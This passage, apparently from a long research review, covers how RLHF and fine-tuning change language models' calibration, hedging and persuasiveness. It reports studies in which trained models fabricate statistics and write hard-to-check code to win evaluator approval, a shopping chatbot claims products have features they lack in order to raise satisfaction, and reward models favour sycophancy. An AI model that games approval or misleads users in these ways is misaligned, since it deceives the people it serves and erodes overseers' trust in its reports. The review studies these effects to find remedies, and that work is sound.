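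If fine-tuning concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, it might also make the model's explanations more alike. To test this, Proskurina and colleagues had each model write five explanations for its chosen answer. After tuning, the five explanations resembled one another more in all nine combinations of model and question set. The variety of wording within a single explanation rose in some cases and fell in others.

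On the common-sense questions, the researchers kept only cases in which both versions chose the same answer, and trimmed the explanations to equal length. The tuned models' explanations were still more alike, by 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, so length and changes of answer don't account for the greater similarity. But similar explanations are a poor measure of confidence, because greater certainty about the answer went with more similar explanations on 78% of these questions for Mistral and only 55% for Llama.

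The change matters to anyone who regenerates a reply to check it, because five very similar explanations for an answer provide less independent support than five different explanations for the same answer.

### Label smoothing

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that SFT alone can damage calibration, even without human raters. Their theoretical explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model's internal representations of different texts less diverse, which weakens the guarantee that its confidence will stay accurate on unfamiliar material.

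The training target also encourages extreme confidence. In ordinary SFT the next token of the example answer counts as the only right one. If that token is "Paris", the training loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to "Paris". The loss keeps falling as p goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. Label smoothing changes the target for each token to

(1 − β) × (1 for the example's token, 0 for any other) + β/K

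where K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and β sets the amount of smoothing. With β = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the target for "Paris" is 0.900001, and the other tokens share the rest equally. Going above 0.9 now increases the loss.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on the same public set of examples, with and without smoothing at β = 0.1, and tested them on MMLU.

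| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Error without | Error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 9.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 5.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 34.1 points | 2.0 points |

Accuracy hardly changed, and calibration also improved with two other training sets. The error also depended on the choice of examples. Without smoothing, Llama 3 8B had an error of 11.3 points after training on one set and 3.8 after training on another.

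Smoothing helped the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 much less. Huang and colleagues explain that a small network with a large vocabulary has difficulty concentrating its probability on one token, so it has less overconfidence to correct. Their experiments stop at SFT, and later reinforcement learning might undo the gain. The experiments also measure only internal probabilities, not wording.

### What is known about current models

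Studies of matched pairs have not kept up with the strongest assistants, whose base versions are generally not public. Developers could fill the gap in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. OpenAI documented the effect of RLHF on calibration in its technical report on GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed later reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none covered calibration.

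Some cards do describe abstention. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Both models are already fine-tuned, so comparing them doesn't show what fine-tuning did to either. The earlier finding that fine-tuning worsens internal calibration still held for open models as recent as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Whether it holds for the leading closed models is unknown, although the GPT-5.2 result shows that at least one of them was overconfident in its answers.

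None of these comparisons included people reading the answers. Someone who asks Llama 3.1 8B grade-school science questions and takes its stated confidence literally might discard many correct answers from the base model, which gives an average confidence of 49%. The same person might accept nearly everything from the tuned model, which averages 90%, including the 18% of its answers that are wrong. Which error is more common in practice depends on how people interpret such numbers. Many users never ask for a confidence figure and have only the wording, length and layout to judge by. Comparing two models doesn't show whether "Thank you for asking" or a neat list makes people more inclined to believe an answer.

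## What raters and reward models prefer

The theory of RLHF assumes that people reward certain styles and that reward models learn to do the same. Researchers can check both assumptions without training a new assistant by varying the style of some answers, asking people to judge them, and having a reward model score similar answers. Human and reward-model preferences run in the same direction for hedging and lists, but reward models often favour padding and jargon that people reject.

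### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first examined what a single quality score captures. One group of paid online workers checked 900 texts, most of them by language models, for ten kinds of error. Another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The workers also struggled to judge facts separately from general quality. When the researchers substituted an answer to a different prompt, workers tended to mark it as less factual, although its facts were no worse.

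In the main experiment, the researchers gave five models a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Workers saw only the answers and marked factual errors in them. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers more carefully themselves. The table shows the share of answers each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Marked wrong by workers | Marked wrong by researchers |
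|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers undercounted errors in every row, most of all in the assertive answers. They also got the order backwards, marking the cautious answers wrong most often when the researchers found them wrong least often. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so their ranking is less certain than the size of the undercount. They had also written the instructions and could presumably recognise the styles.

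Under the guidelines, workers were supposed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked, and median pay was over £13 an hour. This implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair, which is consistent with the earlier description of raters as hurried.

Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. Assertive wording may raise the quality score, or good answers may strike people as assertive. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and workers disliked refusals, which may explain part of the correlation. The figures on missed errors are better evidence of an effect of tone, because the researchers varied the tone themselves.

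Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in their base models and training data.

### Hedging, from the answer to the rater

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied how often models hedge, how users interpret hedging, and where it comes from. They put 284 MMLU questions to nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models, accessed in 2023. Without special instructions, the models expressed certainty or uncertainty in only about 5% of answers. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 16%, and asking them explicitly to state their certainty raised it to 65%.

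Across all the instructions, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Those that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for those that expressed doubt. Expressed confidence was therefore somewhat informative about accuracy, but even answers that expressed certainty were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on MMLU, so the 47% error rate shouldn't be applied to them.

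The researchers then tested how people read these markers of certainty and doubt. They showed 25 participants difficult questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an answer from a fictional AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's…". Without seeing the answer itself, participants chose whether to rely on it or look it up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty or was plain, such as "The answer is", and chose to look it up about 90% of the time when the opening expressed doubt. Answers without a marker therefore sounded confident to these readers, and about 95% of the models' unprompted answers had no marker.

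Three new groups of 25 then played 50 rounds with complete answers and feedback. Participants earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong.

| Marvin's wording | Correct choices, rounds 1–20 | Correct choices, rounds 21–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers sound certain early on | 76% | 86% |
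| Five right answers sound doubtful early on | 66% | 98% |

In the third group, Marvin's wording always matched its accuracy, and participants chose correctly 97% of the time overall. The group that saw overconfident answers relied on 73% of them. That group also did worse than the others in the last 30 rounds, when the wording was reliable again, so a few overconfident answers had a lasting effect. The groups were small, though, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones.

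The 73% was close to the best that participants could do, because they rarely knew the capitals and had little to go on except how certain an answer sounded. In the first 20 rounds, about two-thirds of the answers that sounded certain were right, so relying on all of them would have earned an average of a third of a point per answer. Someone who followed the wording in every round would have chosen correctly 75% of the time, almost exactly what the group achieved.

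Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 to find out where the models' habits came from. The base and SFT versions expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF version expressed certainty more often. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in the same way. The researchers also scored typical openings with a public reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Plain openings averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of doubt −1.86.

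The pattern was much weaker in the preference data behind that reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore slightly favoured answers with neither kind of marker. They chose answers expressing doubt 8% less often than answers expressing certainty.

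Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's gap of 5.89 points between plain and doubtful openings implies that the plain one should win 99.7% of comparisons. The raters showed no preference nearly that strong. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because the reward model scored openings with no answer attached.

The preference data also can't show that raters disliked the hedge itself. Hedged answers are wrong more often, so raters may have rejected some of them for their mistakes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) separated the two for reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of otherwise identical answers. They tested five reward models, including the one that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard reward-model benchmark.

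The researchers argue that a sensible scorer should rank a direct right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. But all five models tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer also cut the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer by 22.6% on average. These reward models penalise hedging itself, even when a hedge would warn the user of an error.

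### Tastes that people do not share

To compare people and reward models directly, Bharadwaj and colleagues built what they call counterfactual pairs. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length, and then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions were rewritten, the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel when the two are compared. The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features (length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness) and collected three human judgements on each pair.

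They used two measures:

- skew, the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the exaggerated version
- miscalibration, the share of pairs in which the reward model disagrees with the human majority

A reward model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them. If people choose the longer answer in 30 pairs out of 100, and the model chooses it in a different 30, both have a skew of 30%, but they disagree on 60 pairs, so the miscalibration is 60%.

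On the controlled pairs, four reward models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time on average, and people chose it about as often. For lists, the reward models seem to have learned a real human preference rather than exaggerated it. The earlier figure from their training data was only 65.5%, probably because those pairs differed in many other ways that diluted the effect of layout.

The results for length and jargon were different:

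| Exaggerated feature | Chosen by people | Chosen by reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

People mostly rejected padded answers and answers full of technical terms, but the reward models chose both far more often. The reward models did even worse on vagueness, choosing the vaguer answer about 61% of the time and disagreeing with people on more than half of the pairs. The researchers judged those pairs themselves because the questions needed expertise. Across all five features, a feature's presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with a strong reward model's preference.

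A reward model can learn a stylistic preference that its raters never had. In the training data, answers with jargon won 54.4% of comparisons against answers without it. A likely explanation is that raters chose expert answers for their substance, those answers often contained technical terms, and the reward models learned to treat the terms themselves as a sign of quality.

The result for length appears to conflict with earlier work by Hosking and colleagues, in which workers scored longer answers higher until the answers became repetitive. But those longer answers probably contained more information, whereas the rewrites by Bharadwaj and colleagues were meant to add only length. People seem to like extra content and dislike padding, and a reward model that relies on length will fail to distinguish the two.

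When choosing between a version that agreed with the user and a neutral one, people split about evenly, and reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did. But three general-purpose chat models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose it about 75–85% of the time. Developers who replace human raters with AI judges to save money could make sycophancy worse. All three models are now old, and newer judges may behave differently.

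### Newer reward models and overcorrection

Developers have known about length bias for years and have selected training data to remove it. Fein and colleagues tested how well this worked on school mathematics problems, where a solution can be longer without being less correct. They compared a wrong solution of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with a version of the correct one padded to about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

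The oldest of the five reward models, from OpenAssistant, chose the right solution more often when it was padded. Several newer models did so less often, and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long right one. Their developers appear to have replaced the bias toward long answers with one toward short answers.

Sycophancy has also persisted. The researchers took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The reward models favoured agreement with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. One of the newer models did so 58% of the time, so a model can rank highly on a general test and still favour sycophantic answers.

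The study also found that scores rose or fell slightly with how typical an answer was of one language model's writing compared with that of others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A reward model with this bias could favour familiar phrasing over better content.

### Repairing the reward model

One remedy is to retrain the reward model on examples that contradict its bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and kept that answer labelled as rejected. This method, counterfactual data augmentation, cut average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% and left scores on a general benchmark almost unchanged.

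Miscalibration fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3 for length, which is well within the margin of error. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement, though these changes could also be due to chance. If the rise for lists is real, it makes sense, because every new example trained the reward model to penalize lists, which people usually liked.

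Other remedies leave the training alone and edit the finished model. Before it gives a score, a reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged h over answers with a feature, such as hedging, and over the same answers without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p. They then removed that direction from every answer:

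h_new = h − (p · h) p

After this edit, the reward models penalised hedging less. They still preferred direct wording for questions they could answer correctly, but preferred hedged wording where they would otherwise have picked the wrong answer. The gaps due to length also narrowed. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% before any edits to 69.3% with all of them applied.

The method needs adjusting for each model. In a related test, the researchers attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and measured how closely the label a reward model preferred correlated with its accuracy. Completely removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The method failed for sycophancy because the researchers could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also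 reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

Simple length corrections have a similar cost. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared several of them on RM-Bench, a test that includes pairs in which the more polished answer is better and pairs in which it is worse. These are the results for FsfairX, a public reward model:

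| Version | Accuracy when the polished answer is better | Accuracy when it is worse | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Fitted length correction | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron edit | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The fitted correction estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. It turned a bias towards polish into a bias against it, and overall accuracy stayed the same. The neuron edit, the researchers' own method, finds the network units whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type or overlap with the question, and fixes them at their median values. It avoided the trade-off but hardly changed the reward model's accuracy. On a second reward model, it raised accuracy on the harder pairs by only about two points.

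Shinoda and colleagues illustrate their method with two answers about why leaves change colour. The reward model FsfairX gave −3.0312 to a long answer with bold type and an invented "autumn hormone", and −3.0468 to a short correct one. The edit reversed the order, but the original scores were nearly equal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they give the wrong answer a 50.4% chance of being preferred.

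### When one bias replaces another

Training with a repaired reward model can still produce a worse assistant. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that reducing the reward for one feature can push training towards a correlated feature. They tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with one of the strong reward models from the earlier audit and subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token in an answer. They repeated each setting four times and then asked the trained models general-knowledge questions.

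| Length penalty | Average answer | Stated confidence | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 204 tokens | 80% | 56% |
| Moderate | 188 tokens | 82% | 52% |
| Strong | 170 tokens | 84% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the models also became more confident and much less accurate, and their confidence became less useful for finding errors. The chance that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 61%, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the training had worked. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and factual accuracy unchanged.

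Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the length penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models already score lower. The figures only partly support this, since the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points and 15 of those came from the fall in accuracy. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but the researchers did not test directly whether the reward for sounding confident caused the change. They used one assistant and one reward model, and with the strong penalty the 95% interval for accuracy ran from 29% to 52%.

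The researchers also prove that no test of a reward model on a fixed set of answers can rule out such damage. Their proof uses a simplified case in which all features vary on the same scale and the reward is their sum. Removing the reward for length then changes the average level of any other feature by

−c / β

where c is that feature's correlation with length in the starting model's answers, and β is the weight of the drift penalty from the earlier formula for RLHF. Suppose the starting model's longer answers tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.5. With a β of 1, removing the reward for length lowers accuracy by half a standard deviation. If its longer answers tend to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.5, the same repair raises accuracy by the same amount. A test on fixed answers gives identical results in both cases, because it takes no account of what the starting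 model tends to write.

Published length corrections can also fail when a reward model is used to choose between answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues retested the fitted length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts together, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the same prompt, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. When the researchers used one corrected reward model to pick the best of many solutions to mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

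Removing a direction did better in the same tests, improving the chosen answers for four of the five reward models. Fein and Lamparth developed that method, so independent tests would be useful. They and their colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and found that none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it. Twelve of them reported better results after training or selection but did not track other features that might have changed.

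Correcting several biases at once might reduce the risk. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the last step of a reward model, where it combines its internal numbers into a score. It prepares a separate edit for each feature, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, then applies those that matter most for a new set of answers, without needing to know which answers people preferred. Averaged over five reward models, it raised accuracy on three tests of bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The largest gain was on pairs of answers in which style and human preference conflict, but accuracy there rose only from 33% to 51%, about the same as random guessing.

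Liu and colleagues also trained two small assistants with the original and edited versions of one reward model and used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge the results. For Qwen3 4B, the average answer grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. The edited version also produced less sycophancy in both assistants, and judged quality was higher for Qwen and unchanged for Llama 3.2 3B. A test on fixed answers can't replace this kind of check. But the comparison measured only quality, verbosity, sycophancy and length, so it could have missed a fall in factual accuracy or a rise in misplaced confidence like the one that followed the length penalty.

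## Experiments that change the training and measure the result

In a training experiment, researchers take one model, train it further with a reward or a set of examples they have chosen, and compare the result with the original. This can show them which part of fine-tuning caused a difference, which they can't learn by comparing published models. They can also see what an assistant learns from a reward, which audits of reward models don't cover. The length-penalty test described above was a small experiment of this kind. Three larger projects trained models for approval, customer satisfaction and warmth, all using models from 2024 or earlier.

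### Approval without accuracy

The best-known of these experiments, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used two tasks. In the reading task, a model had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about a long passage, and argue for its choice. In the coding task, it had to write a Python program that passed every test for a problem, about 34 on average. The starting models were a 7B Llama 2 and a 7B DeepSeek coding model, which had learned the format of each task through SFT.

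The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

- for reading, a task-specific reward model that predicted whether people would accept an answer and its argument
- also for reading, a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models
- for code, a check of whether the program passed the two easiest tests

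The two easy tests simulated a reviewer with little time. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The check's verdicts correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, while evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63. The coding run wasn't strictly RLHF, because its reward came from a program rather than a model fitted to human preferences. It was closer to training with verifiable rewards, which many developers now use, but its test suite was far too short.

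Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

| Reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | False acceptance rate |
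|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Code, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three runs, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

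The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of a model got wrong. Each reading question had just one wrong option, so both versions argued for the same wrong answer. The rise of about 24 points must therefore come from the arguments, not the choice of answer.

Less diligent or less able evaluators don't explain the result. Depending on the run, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions for both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

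The time limits matter, however, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. With three minutes, evaluators had to skim and rely on the model's argument. People with more time would probably catch more errors, although the crowd workers in the earlier study by Hosking and colleagues seem to have worked about as fast.

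Before this training, the reading model had learned the task from only 531 examples, and its arguments were often incoherent. Some of the rise in false acceptance may have come from its arguments becoming competent. If so, a polished commercial assistant would have less room to become more convincing.

The evaluators' stated confidence is harder to interpret. After the model was trained, they marked more of its wrong reading answers as correct with 100% confidence. But the pay scheme, at least for code, discouraged them from expressing doubt. A correct verdict earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%, a wrong one earned $1 at 100% and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator who had no idea whether a program worked would average $5 by claiming 100% confidence, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues therefore warn against treating the confidence labels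 as true probabilities.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

The evaluators' written reasons for their verdicts helped the researchers work out what had changed. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the starting model's was sometimes irrelevant or even supported the other option, while the trained model's looked like proper sources. When asked about funding for open-access journals, the trained model backed the wrong answer with statistics about national economies that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The evaluator agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

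The trained model also selected real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which made checking against the text less useful. Its arguments were more consistent than the starting model's. In one case the starting model began by defending option A and finished by defending option B, which evaluators noticed easily. The trained model made subtler reasoning errors, such as a false claim about causation.

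In code, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow than the starting model's. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test set and the starting model's passed 58.3%. The evaluator caught the error in the starting model's program, because its structure was clear, but accepted the trained model's program.

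Some of this is content, such as a made-up statistic, and some is presentation, such as a consistent tone or a tangled layout, which can go with any claim. The experiment therefore shows that the whole answer became more persuasive, but not how much of the effect came from style.

### When the reward checks the answer

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a perfect reward to find out whether reinforcement learning itself caused the problem. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right option, and the coding model only for passing every test. Evaluators judged 160 of the original 250 questions.

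Accuracy rose this time, while approval rose slightly or fell. False acceptance increased much less than before. The imperfect reward therefore caused most of the harm.

Approval changed only slightly. The reading model was right more often, but the new reward did nothing to improve its explanations, and evaluators found them unconvincing and often chose "unsure". A developer who judged the two training methods by approval would have picked the one that made people worse at spotting errors. For code, where evaluators could run the program, their confidence became better calibrated.

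### What the models could not see

The main objection concerns the reading task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found two problems that the original paper hadn't mentioned. The reward models were not given the passage, so they couldn't check answers against it. The model in training was given only the start of the passage, cut to fit a limit of 482 tokens. GPT-4o rated the remaining text as insufficient to determine the right answer in about 86–88% of cases.

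A model in that position has to guess, so the reward can only favour guesses that sound good. Chandna and colleagues noticed the problem because the copies they trained gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

They then repeated the run with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

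Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that popular training software often truncates text, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates human raters who have no time to check long documents. They regard the experiment as a "model organism", a deliberately simple case for studying a problem, and still consider the misleading behaviour unintended.

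The second argument is partly convincing, because someone rating an answer about medieval trade usually has no reference text either. Hiding the passage from the model that must answer the question is harder to defend, because that removed any chance of earning reward through accuracy. The reading result is best understood as showing what happens when the model cannot know the right answer and the reward cannot depend on it. The repaired run fits the earlier theory that training on approval favours truth where the reward can detect it.

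Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining errors were more convincing. Even if they were, users might be better off. Suppose false acceptance had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original. With the model at 49% accuracy before training, people would accept about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions. With it at 72% afterwards, they would accept about 20, because fewer answers would be wrong, though each error would be harder to catch.

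The coding result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that about 30% of problem descriptions were cut off and that programs could be no longer than 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The coding study was also small. It had only ten evaluators, and the increase in their error rates only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

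### A shopping assistant trained for satisfaction

A second group, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), built a setting in *RLHS* where the assistant always had the relevant facts. In an imaginary shop, a chatbot advises on three products for a customer who needs some feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot sees a table of features that the customer can't see. Sometimes a feature is listed as "not specified".

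The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on about 10,000 comparisons between conversations. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and made the comparisons. It gave its verdict straight after the conversation, before it was told whether the purchase was any good. The training therefore imitated RLHF, with an AI in place of the human judge.

As training went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose, but the real value of their purchases fell. In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group examined what the trained chatbots told customers. The table shows how often the Llama 3 chatbot claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

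| What the chatbot's table showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Unlike the reading model in the previous experiment, this chatbot had access to the facts and had been fairly good at reporting them. The Llama 2 version changed in much the same way.

The researchers also measured four kinds of misleading language that don't always involve a false statement. The percentages are the increases they report, in order, in the shop, in 2,400 situations involving 100 kinds of advice-giving assistant, and on political questions.

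| Kind | Meaning | Shop | Advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Attractive wording with no substance | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

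One customer wanted a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the chatbot correctly named the two models that had one and recommended the cheaper, at $302. After training, it recommended a $268 model whose filter type was unknown, calling it the cheapest option that "may" meet the requirement. It praised that model's price and bagless design but didn't mention that the other two had the filter.

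Training on approval often reduces expressions of doubt, but here the chatbot used more vague qualifiers, such as "may". A customer could easily take "may" as a cautious yes, when the chatbot had no evidence either way. Counting epistemic markers won't reveal this unless someone also checks what evidence the model had.

A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, did the labelling. To test it, the researchers asked 1,200 people to judge 30 of the conversations. The participants hardly agreed with one another, scoring from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. o3-mini matched the majority view 70–90% of the time. In a second test, individual participants accepted 89–96% of its labels, but they had read its reasons first, which probably influenced them. The figures on false product claims are more reliable than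 those on the four kinds of language because the product table shows what was true, although a language model still had to interpret what the chatbot had claimed.

### Indifference or a low bar for saying yes?

*Machine Bullshit* also offers a test of the idea, discussed earlier, that RLHF makes models indifferent to truth. Its authors estimate the chatbot's internal belief by asking a yes-or-no question about a feature and reading off the probability of "yes". They then compare these beliefs with what the chatbot told customers, using a "Bullshit Index":

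index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the belief and the claim. An index of 0 means that claims follow beliefs exactly (or invert them exactly, as a consistent liar's would), and an index of 1 means that the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training. The researchers conclude that the chatbot still had the facts but was less committed to reporting them.

The index can also rise because a chatbot says yes at a lower level of belief, even if its claims still depend entirely on its beliefs. Suppose its beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it says yes whenever its belief exceeds 50%, the correlation between its beliefs and its claims is 0.87 and the index is 0.13. If it says yes whenever its belief exceeds 2%, the correlation falls to 0.24 and the index rises to 0.76.

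The trained chatbot said a feature was present in 98% of cases where it was and 68% of cases where it was not. Its claims still had some connection with the facts, so "indifferent" is too strong, though the difference would be of little use to a customer.

### Asking for feedback after the outcome

The shop experiments suggest collecting feedback later as a remedy. A customer who rates the chatbot right after a conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess by exaggerating, but it can't change whether the television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the purchase and its result before the simulated customer gave a rating, so exaggeration no longer earned a reward.

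Each of 200 participants chatted with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B using prewritten questions and replies, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The benefit score is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on its price.

| Feedback used in training | Rating after the chat (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Average benefit | Regret rate |
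|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People who had just received bad advice gave nearly the same first satisfaction ratings as people who had received good advice, so a company that collected ratings at the end of each chat couldn't have told the two systems apart. This is the group's clearest result with real users, because it links a misleading answer to the bad decision that followed.

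The human study didn't include the original chatbot, before either kind of training. It shows that immediate feedback produced a worse assistant than delayed feedback, but the evidence that immediate feedback made the original worse comes from simulation. The shop is also an extreme case, since customers couldn't check the product details anywhere else. Training for immediate satisfaction in the shop did little damage on a general test of hallucination, where the resulting chatbot scored 0.43, against 0.44 for the original and 0.50 for the one trained on simulated outcomes.

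### Warmth learned by imitation

The third project did not use rewards. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether teaching a model a friendlier style also changes the facts it gives. They had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. They told it to keep the meaning and the facts the same.

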